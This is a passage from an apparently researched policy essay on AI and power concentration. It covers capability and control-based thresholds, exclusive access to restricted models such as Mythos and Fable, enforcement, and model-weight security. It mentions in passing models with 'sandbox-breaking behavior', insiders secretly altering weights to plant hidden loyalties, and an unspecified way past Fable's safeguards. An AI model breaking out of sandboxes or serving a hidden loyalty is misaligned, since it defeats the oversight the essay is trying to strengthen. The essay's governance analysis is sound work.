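Much of the agreement also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any two tests will rank a 2026 model above a 2019 model, because the newer one is better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the single factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. That is still high, but a threshold has to distinguish between the newest models, which differ much less.

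There are signs that those models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from early 2023 to early 2024, but 64 percent among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contained only four models, however, far too few to establish a trend. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* found that four skills predicted missing scores much better than one did. But its test-takers included humans, who do better than models on visual puzzles and worse on science questions, so some of the improvement may come from differences between humans and models.

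Statistical analyses haven't established how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* reports that one research team identified three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another researcher identified one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that principal component analysis, the method Krakauer and Epoch AI used, doesn't provide a testable model of the data.

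Even a single strong factor could have two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent explanation in a weaker second factor, which it calls "Claudiness" because Claude models tend to be good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics.

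The difference matters for power concentration because, if the contingent explanation is right, abilities rise together only while developers want them to. An executive or a government could then pay to improve military planning alone, and the general index might barely change.

### Persuasion scores and the problem of weights

Persuasion alone is already hard to capture in one threshold, because different tests rank models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25.

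Most tests of rational persuasion tracked general capability, but two of the three reliable manipulation tests didn't. A general index might therefore give some warning that a model is good at rational persuasion, but much less warning that it is good at deception.

Some of the disagreement comes from refusals, which Dementaviciute and colleagues scored as zero. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. A low persuasion score may therefore show only that a model refuses to manipulate people. An insider with a helpful-only version wouldn't face those refusals, so evaluators who want to warn of power concentration should test that version.

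The choice of test could determine whether the composite score reaches its threshold. If a different persuasion test gave the illustrative model a score of 1.0 instead of 0.6, the model's equally weighted average would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

The weights in a composite matter only if the four scores can move separately. If the scores always rose together, any set of weights would rank models in the same order, and the composite would add little to a general index. Nobody has the data to set the weights. An employer can check which parts of an entrance exam predict good work by following the people it hires. To weight hacking against persuasion in the same way, researchers would need to study many successful and failed attempts to seize power with AI, but they have no such cases.

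The weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index are unsuitable for this purpose because they reflect how much each benchmark reveals about a model's general capability. A very informative mathematics test can therefore count for more than a test of a skill that would help someone plotting to seize power. Researchers could instead ask experts on coups to propose weights. This would make the assumptions public, but the experts would be extrapolating from coups in which humans did all the work.

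### Training computation as a stand-in for breadth

Regulators have used a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

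These thresholds are based on the idea that more training tends to make a general-purpose model better at many things at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. On their central estimate, ten times as much computation improves a model by about as much as eight months of progress at the frontier.

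A developer can also calculate the amount of computation before training starts, and a model can't lower that figure by refusing a task or deliberately underperforming. These advantages are especially useful when the developer might want to hide what its model can do.

But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation and stay under a fixed limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained at a limit of 10^25 operations with about 2.8 × 10^23 two years later, less than 3 percent of the limit. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three families of Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. Even if the computation needed only halved each year, it would fall to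 a quarter in two years.

The figure also leaves out computation that contributes to a model's ability in other ways. A small model can learn from the output of a larger one (distillation), and any model may do better with more computation when someone uses it. The total doesn't show whether the developer used the computation to improve persuasion, hacking or chemistry, either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore treats a large training run as a reason to put a model in a higher-risk category, but doesn't treat a small one as proof that the model belongs in a lower one.

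### Proposals that combine domains

The same paper, published in September 2026, proposes rating a system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. Each rating indicates one of three tiers, and the system goes into the highest tier indicated. This is a version of the "any" rule, so a developer can't get a powerful model into a lower tier by calling it educational.

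The autonomy rating has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change how it runs. A system that works for long periods with authority to act could enter the top tier even if its test scores alone would put it in the middle one. A plotter needs fewer people if AI can act without supervision, which the autonomy rating captures and skill tests miss. But only vetted organisations could use systems in the top tier, so the scheme could also make exclusive access more likely.

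Anterola and colleagues address the subject more directly, since they name power concentration among the risks that automated AI research could worsen. But their threshold for such research measures the pace of progress and doesn't combine the skills that a seizure of power would require. No one seems to have published a composite threshold specifically for power concentration.

Anthropic's composite score for misuse, ARiES, combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. A user can get up to 35 points for threat, based partly on clear harmful intent and technical skill. The score draws on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's API, so it might not cover an executive who uses an unreleased model in some other way.

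None of the five rules for combining capability scores accounts for the user, who may already have what the model lacks. Under the "every" rule, the illustrative model gets only 0.4 because it is poor at labour. But a president with loyal officials, a shrewd chief of staff and the support of most voters doesn't need its help with labour, strategy or persuasion, so only its cyber score of 0.9 matters for him. An opposition leader with no staff and little support might need all four skills, and the model's weakness at labour could be decisive for her. Whichever rule the evaluators chose, the model's composite score would be the same for both users.

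## Triggers based on who controls a system

A control-based trigger depends on who can use or direct an AI system and how exclusively. It would treat a president and an opposition leader differently even if they used the same model, which has the same capability score in either case. The companies' frameworks contain only hints of such a trigger, like Anthropic's promise to delay its work if it has a significant lead. But competition law has long applied special rules to dominant companies, and in 2026 developers repeatedly limited their most powerful models to a few selected users.

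### Four quantities to measure

Much of exclusive access can be measured with four quantities that a company could report and an auditor could check.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the developer's best internal model and what others can use | Give both models the same tests, with the same token budget and no refusals | Rivals' internal models are secret too |
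| How long the gap lasts | Record when internal use began and when others got an equal model | Nobody knows the end date in advance |
| People who can use a helpful-only model without monitoring | Inspect access logs and permissions | Some people can give themselves permission |
| Holder's share of computing power | Combine chip sales, data centre records and cloud contracts | Owners rent chips to other companies |

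The size of a developer's capability lead depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose a developer's internal model scores 165 on a capability index, a rival's internal model scores 163, and the best public model scores 150. The developer is 2 points ahead of its rival but 15 points ahead of a parliament that relies on the public model. An auditor would have to compare the internal model with the models each group can use, and test each skill separately, because general indices barely cover hacking or persuasion.

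A gap in points is easier to understand as a length of time:

lead in years = gap in points ÷ points gained per year

The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. A follower improving at that pace from 15 points behind would need about a year to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would probably have improved further by then.

If progress sped up to 30 points a year, the same gap would be a lead of only six months. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR has estimated, with many uncertainties, that internal models are roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. A faster pace complicates any trigger stated in months. A company that releases its models after four months is 5 points ahead of the public at the old pace and 10 points ahead at the new one, though its lead in months hasn't changed. A trigger stated in points would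 reflect the difference, but nobody knows how much each point would help in a struggle for power. Recording the lead in both months and points seems best.

A trigger based on how long a gap lasts must also use either the gap's age so far or a forecast, because the total duration is known only after the gap closes. Age is more objective, but someone plotting to seize power might do the most damage in the first few weeks, before the gap is old enough to activate the trigger.

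Reducing the number of unmonitored users can increase the risk of a coup. If 500 employees can use a helpful-only model without monitoring, one of them may misuse it, but a chief executive who plots with it has no advantage over the other 499. The risk is highest if only the chief executive can use it. If nobody can, the risk is low, but Forethought warns that the guardrails must be impossible to circumvent, since a person who got around them would be the only one with access. Forethought suggests making such models available only through an interface that logs their use, requiring several people's permission, or not training them at all. Auditors should therefore check who could change the permissions as well as who has them now.

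Ownership can be a misleading guide to who controls computing power. Suppose a developer rents 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and uses three-fifths of it to serve customers. Its leaders direct the remaining 4 percent to their own projects, but they could direct all 10 percent if they cut the customers off. An auditor would want both figures. The chips themselves are easy to trace to their source. Stead and Hobbs note that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. This concentration is worrying in itself, but it means a regulator could learn a great deal from the two companies' sales records.

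### How soon others catch up

Models with downloadable weights limit how long exclusive access can last, because people can use them without anyone's permission. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that these models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, a gap that had narrowed by July 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, based on its general index, was about three months on average. The figures differ partly because the cyber tasks cover a narrower range of skills than the index.

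Neither figure includes the period before the leading model's release. If a developer uses a model internally for four months, and an equally good open-weight model appears three months after the release, the developer has been ahead of open-weight users for seven months. An average also poorly predicts the lag after a sudden jump in capability, which is when exclusive access is most valuable.

Rival companies may catch up sooner. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched the first version of Mythos Preview, within weeks of its announcement, on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. The prediction set a higher bar because it concerned many companies, whereas the arrival of a single independent rival makes the biggest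 difference to power concentration.

### Who could use the restricted models of 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June, the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. Anthropic consulted the US government and others about the expansion but chose the partners itself.

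The public waited about two months for any model of this class. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone by 10 June, according to Geo.tv's *Anthropic releases Mythos AI disguised as ‘Claude Fable 5' for everyone* (2026). Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that pass risky questions to a weaker model. The version without cyber restrictions went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

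On 12 June the US government took over the decision by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards, but that in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws.

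Around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before everyone else, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The commerce secretary said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The order, sent in a single letter, cut off hundreds of millions of people within hours and did not mention Anthropic's American employees, though there may have been a good security reason for it.

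OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes its two tiers. Blue offers general-purpose models adapted for defensive work. Red offers models that are specially trained to find flaws and test attacks on them, and that refuse fewer risky requests. Daybreak companies got GPT-6 Astra first when OpenAI released it in September, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. The wider release had tighter limits on cyber functions. On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and invited organisations to join Daybreak. Here too the developer chose who got access, though the US government had earlier asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced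 AI models*.

Some models are unavailable even to partners. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with a model it had not released. Other mathematicians could check the proofs but couldn't use the model to write their own. In November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence published a proof it had obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model, which shows that a developer can also give a favoured outsider early access.

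| Case | Who could use it | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | About two months until a restricted model of the same class became public |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers at first, then about 100 American organisations | US government | 19 days |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions | Selected organisations | OpenAI | From September; a specialised successor still required an application in November |
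| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Still unreleased when the papers appeared in October |

Vetted organisations have had exclusive access to the unrestricted Mythos models for longer than the two months shown in the table. Anthropic still offered the latest version only to these organisations in November, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price had fallen by about two-thirds since April, to $8 per million input tokens, so for many users getting permission was now a bigger barrier than the price.

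These cases show that counting organisations is a poor way to measure how widely power is spread, although none involved an attempt to seize power and restricting access was probably sensible in most of them. None of the named launch partners of Project Glasswing was a court, a legislature or an opposition party. Cisco and CrowdStrike are partners in both companies' programmes, so adding the two lists would count them twice. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic as well as partners. All the partners also depended on the same supplier and the same government's permission, as they discovered in June.

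A party should count as independent only if the holder doesn't own it and can't easily cut off its access. By that standard, it may be that none of the 200 partners were independent. Their access was still valuable, because a power company that uses the model to repair its software remains safer after losing access. But the company could not use the model to investigate the model's supplier.

### Laws that start from the holder

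Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for regulating companies rather than individual models. Their rules would cover a developer if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeded a set amount. They expect the rules to cover only five to ten companies in the United States.

Supporters of triggers based on who controls a system mainly argue that legal definitions of a dangerous model soon become outdated. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many leading ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less computation than that. Training is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to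 include failed runs or the computation that produced artificial training data. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that models may one day learn continuously, in which case there would be no finished model to measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan weren't writing about power concentration. But unlike a capability score, a spending test gives regulators a reason to examine the whole company, including threats from insiders, before anyone knows which model is dangerous. It is no better than a capability score at showing whether one executive has exclusive access to a model.

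Several existing laws already use some property of the holder or its market.

| Rule | When it applies | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (strictest duties) | The developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A laboratory that sells nothing |
| EU Digital Markets Act | A platform has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users, and its owner has €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion | A powerful model with few users |
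| US merger guidelines of 2023 | A merger makes a concentrated market noticeably more concentrated | A lead that comes from research |
| EU AI Act (reach criterion) | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model | A privately held model |

SB 53 counts the revenue of a company's affiliates. It also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is unusually relevant to exclusive access. But the most exclusive holder might be a laboratory that is funded by investors and never sells access to its model. Neither that laboratory nor a government project would have any revenue. A test based on spending would catch the laboratory, and the government project too if the law covered public bodies.

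The Digital Markets Act presumes that a large platform is a "gatekeeper", which must follow rules such as not favouring its own products. To count as entrenched, a platform normally has to meet the user threshold in each of the last three years. This resembles a rule about how long a lead lasts, though three years would be far too long for AI. A company can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds. This flexibility would be useful for AI, where any fixed number is likely to be wrong.

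Merger authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. One company with the whole market scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Under the American guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the score by more than 100. The same formula gives computing power a score of about 1,500, below the 1,800 threshold, if Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have a bit over 22 percent and many small owners share the rest. In the chip market, Nvidia's 83 percent share alone adds almost 6,900 to the score.

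The formula can't show whether a company is using its chips to serve customers or to plan a coup. Authorities also apply it only when companies merge, so a developer that pulled ahead through automated research would never face a review. It would be more useful if regulators calculated it every few months.

The EU AI Act's reach criterion is the opposite of a trigger for exclusive access. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 business users can use it. That makes sense for accidents and misuse, which become more likely with more users. Mythos Preview, with about 200 partner organisations, would have fallen far short of that number, and a model that only one executive could use would fall even further short. The Commission also considers other criteria, including training computation, so such a model could still fall under the Act, but its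 exclusivity would make that less likely.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes every useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Revenue and user numbers are popular because companies already track them. Nobody yet tracks how many months pass between a model's first internal use and the date when an independent party can use an equally good one, although a developer could do so by recording dates and running tests.

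### An illustrative combined rule

A rule for exclusive access could work in two stages. The following is only an illustration, and all the numbers are placeholders.

Any organisation, public or private, that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and computing power would have to report the four quantities to several oversight bodies every month. Special duties would then apply to a model if all three of these conditions held:

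- **Capability:** it scores at least 155 on a general index, or reaches an existing threshold for hacking or automated research.
- **Lead:** it is more than six months ahead of the best model that anyone can use without the holder's permission.
- **Access:** fewer than five independent parties can use it at full strength.

| Situation | Score | Lead | Independent parties | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
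| One company keeps its model to itself | 160 | 12 months | 0 | Yes |
| Three rivals have equally good models | 160 | None | 0 | No |
| Auditors, legislators and others can use the model | 160 | 12 months | 5 | No |
| The model is too weak to help much | 140 | 12 months | 0 | No |

A capability threshold of 155 would treat the first three situations the same way. The combined rule distinguishes between them, though it depends heavily on how regulators define each term.

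Whether the duties would apply to Mythos Preview depends heavily on which partner organisations count as independent. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's own index, which would satisfy the capability condition. If all the partner organisations counted as independent, the duties would never apply. If none did, the result would depend on the model's lead. Epoch AI's central estimate put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, which would be enough. But it put GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead of the trend, so once GPT-5.5 was public, Mythos Preview's lead fell to four or five months, which would be too short. The duties would therefore have applied for a few weeks at most, and Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain enough that this result could change too.

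A short period of extra oversight would have been reasonable here, starting when Anthropic was most clearly ahead and ending when another company offered a comparable model.

The duties should depend on the skill, and not simply be to release the model. Forethought would share some skills widely and allow others only under oversight, so a rule based on its proposals would set different duties for each group.

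| Skill | Who should have it | Who should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | No special arrangement if the public has it |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, before anyone else | Several people, to make sure they repair flaws and don't exploit them |
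| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can create loyalties others can't detect | Auditors, with access to records of use |
| Weapons research | Few people | Several government bodies, including legislators |

Although a general-purpose model has all these skills, a developer could share some and restrict others. For example, it could give legislators a version that provides its best strategic advice but won't write attacks on software. Anthropic already does something close to this with Fable and Mythos. Such filters make mistakes, but Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

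The rule would forbid anyone at the company, including the chief executive, to use a helpful-only model alone and without monitoring. It would also require the developer to tell outside overseers which projects use the most computing power. Forethought proposes showing this kind of information to representatives of all the major parties in the legislature, so that a governing party could not keep it to itself.

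### Hidden models and divided companies

The rule assumes that someone outside the company knows the model exists, and a company that never releases a model doesn't have to explain a delay. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that little is publicly known about how developers use their models internally. They expect that as automated research becomes more commercially valuable, developers will keep more of their best systems in-house, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

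This is the main reason to begin with spending. An executive may be able to hide a model, but it is much harder to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips and electricity. If a company's known models account for only half of the computing power it uses, auditors can ask what the other half was for. The company could still lie by describing a secret project as failed experiments. And if AI research becomes cheap enough, a dangerous project might not need much computing power.

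Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a "system card", a document on a model's abilities and safety, before using the model internally, and share the most important information with selected employees and government agencies. Some of this may not require new laws. The researchers examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that the word "deploy" in most of them could be interpreted to include internal use.

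Under their proposal for tiered access inside companies, each employee gets only the access their work requires. This makes accidents and leaks less likely, but it also moves the company closer to the situation in which only its leaders can use the best model. They pair tiered access with an oversight board and a team that supervises internal use, but the combination would help against a coup only if these bodies could overrule the leaders.

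A developer could also restructure to avoid the rule, for example by dividing its spending between two subsidiaries, or by giving the model to five companies it controls and calling them independent parties. Competition law offers tested ways to prevent this. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together, and the Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting their services to stay below its thresholds. It would be harder to stop a developer from splitting the model itself into specialists, such as one for hacking and one for planning, each with a low general score. The alternative condition about existing thresholds would catch the hacking specialist, but perhaps not the planning specialist, since no company has a threshold for political planning.

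### Leaders who have done nothing wrong

A company can have a long lead simply because its researchers are better. The combined rule would burden that company but not a careless rival six months behind. The rule might also start to apply through no action of the company's own, since a leader's advantage grows whenever a rival withdraws its model, as Anthropic had to do in June.

A more serious problem is that a badly designed rule could give companies an incentive to release dangerous models to everyone, because doing so would free them from their duties. Under such a rule, Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases would look like an offence, though it was meant to improve safety. The illustrative rule avoids this because a company can meet the access condition by giving five trusted parties access, and can then delay the public release for as long as safety requires.

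This is also fairly cheap, because giving auditors and a few legislators' advisers access to an existing model costs much less than retraining it or stopping development. A company might even welcome the arrangement as a defence against suspicion about its lead. But outsiders might leak trade secrets, and a company might withhold a test result or slow its research to keep its lead just under six months. Regulators could reduce that temptation by making the duties increase gradually with the lead.

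Other proposals, such as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would narrow access to a model as its capability rises. That principle is sound for a tool that helps strangers do harm, but without a minimum number of independent parties, it would allow access to be limited to one person. Adding such a minimum would be a small change, since MAIAM already requires access for auditors in its top two tiers.

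### Who would enforce it

A company can't credibly enforce a rule against its own leaders. The government could enforce it instead, since it can demand records, impose fines and stop a project. But an official who knows which company has the best model and can decide who uses it also gains a lot of power.

The suspension in June is a mild example of the danger. The order came without a detailed explanation and took effect the same day, and American organisations got their access back first. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. An administration that did this could use a control-based trigger to punish a company that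 offended it.

Another candidate is a self-regulatory organisation, in which the companies write and enforce rules that bind all frontier developers, under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. A member could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Rivals would have a motive to notice if one company was pulling ahead, and the expertise to test its claims, but they might also use the rules to slow it down or learn its methods. Lawfare acknowledges the common fear that the industry would capture such a body, and argues that careful design can prevent this. However, if the president controlled the supervising agency, the organisation would check a company's chief executive much better than it would check the president.

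*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, define access tiers, coordinated by an international standards body. Foreign institutes would be harder for one government to control, and some already have relevant experience. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security. But the order in June barred all foreign nationals from the models it covered, and a similar order could immediately stop a foreign institute's work.

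Dividing the powers would probably be safer. A technical body could measure the lead, a legislative committee that includes the opposition could receive the results, and a court could order the developer to give more parties access. Any of the three could demand a new test. This would be slower than giving one agency all the powers, and a six-month lead leaves little time for appeals. A temporary duty to preserve logs and admit auditors could therefore take effect at once, while the court considered whether to order wider access.

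Penalties would have to be large enough to deter violations. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the companies subject to its strictest duties. But no fine would deter someone who expected to take over a country. Against such a person, the useful part of the rule is the access it gives other people beforehand, provided that the person can't revoke it.

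## The conflict between securing model weights and spreading access

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the usual response is to guard its weights more closely. This is largely compatible with giving auditors, legislators or rival companies access to the model, since they can use it without holding a copy. But some security measures also reduce the number of people who can see what a company's leaders do with the model, which can make a power grab easier.

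### What a crossed threshold requires

Developers guard model weights because a stolen copy is very cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and puts the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends stronger security at higher capability thresholds. If a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. If a model can replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, or can automate AI research, the developer would probably need security that stops most hacking operations by leading states. Anthropic does not promise to follow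 these or its other recommendations for the industry.

The recommendation for automated research makes an exception for developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Good enforcement could therefore make it safer to share models, because a developer would have less to fear from rivals bound by the same rules.

### RAND's five security levels

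RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They estimated which attackers could use each method and assigned defences accordingly. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security | Example of a measure |
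|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Staff log in with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Not specified | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
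| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

At the fifth level, everyone who enters the secure area is supervised, and hardware disables most communication. Even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND also calls for protection equivalent to what US rules require for top-secret "compartmented" information, under which people learn only what their work requires.

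The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure them without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND points out that better interfaces would ease the dispute, because most people who work with a model never need to read its weights directly.

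The limit on outgoing data shows how this can work:

time needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ fastest rate at which data can leave

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and only 10 kilobytes can leave the secure network each second. A thief would need more than six years to copy them. The same connection could carry over 1,500 words of English a second, enough to serve a few dozen auditors at once. A busy public service might need 10 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in little more than two days. Limited access for overseers is therefore much easier to secure than access for everyone. RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave the network, and some thought it both ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate use.

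### What developers have reached

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve its fifth security level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements that AI data centres can meet without sacrificing too much productivity. Some companies may have been far below that level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice that wouldn't meet even RAND's second level.

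Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic says that these protections aim to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but that it can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

The roadmap also reports progress on more extreme measures, such as isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that these were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to find out how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had spent less effort on the corresponding physical security, such as guards and locked rooms.

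Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. Its policy recommends roughly RAND's fourth security level for models that can do this. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but it is targeting July 2027 for its broadest set of security improvements. It can revise these public goals, and a capability threshold does little to prevent theft if a model reaches it before the security is in place.

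### How strong security can concentrate power

Suppose that 500 employees work directly with a company's best model, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If an executive misuses the model, each also has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting it. The company then cuts the group to 20 people. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one steals the weights in a given year falls from about 39 percent to about 2 percent, but the chance that at least one reports the misuse also falls, from over 99.9 percent to about 33 percent.

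| People with access | Chance that someone steals the weights in a year | Chance that someone reports the executive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but the conflict is real. The cut makes theft much less likely, but it also gives the executive a good chance of going unreported. The company can avoid most of this conflict by letting, say, only 20 people access the weights while hundreds can still read records of who is using the model and for what.

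Securing a secret without restricting access to it is harder when the secret is an idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to research discoveries, which a spy can learn from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company that wants to protect these discoveries has a reason to stop its teams from talking to each other. But an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that it is building a secret loyalty into a model, and colleagues who never discuss their work can't combine what they know to discover it.

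Security measures can also exclude outside testers. Forethought wants auditors who look for secret loyalties to have comprehensive access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code that produced them, which an interface that returns only answers doesn't provide. The auditors could work under supervision inside the secure building, but the developer would then control their access. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and in its roadmap it set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on their funding, access and independence.

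The most demanding security could also lengthen a developer's private lead. RAND says that serving a model to customers at the fifth security level would require hardware that doesn't exist yet. If a threshold required that level today, the developer could use the model in its isolated facility, but the public would have to wait. The developer's employees might gain six months of extra progress from the model while engineers worked out how to serve it safely.

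### How weak security can concentrate power

Theft is a poor way to spread power, even though it gives a second group the model, because the thieves select themselves. A powerful intelligence service is the group most likely to steal a well-guarded model, and it has no reason to share its copy with a court or an opposition party. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a malicious state that uses a stolen model in its army, surveillance system and economy to establish a stable totalitarian regime. If the state keeps the theft secret, its opponents won't know that they need better defences.

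The thief could also be a faction within the developer's own country. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, but it warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A faction that could send police to the data centre might not need to hack anything.

Weak security also helps people who want to change a model without stealing it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to make it serve their own goals. Governments and armies that trusted the original would then depend on a system that secretly obeyed someone else. Anthropic's proposals for regulation (2026) count stolen weights as a critical safety incident, and also malicious changes to weights, but only if the changes are unauthorised. If a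 chief executive has the authority to approve a change, a secret loyalty ordered by that executive might not qualify.

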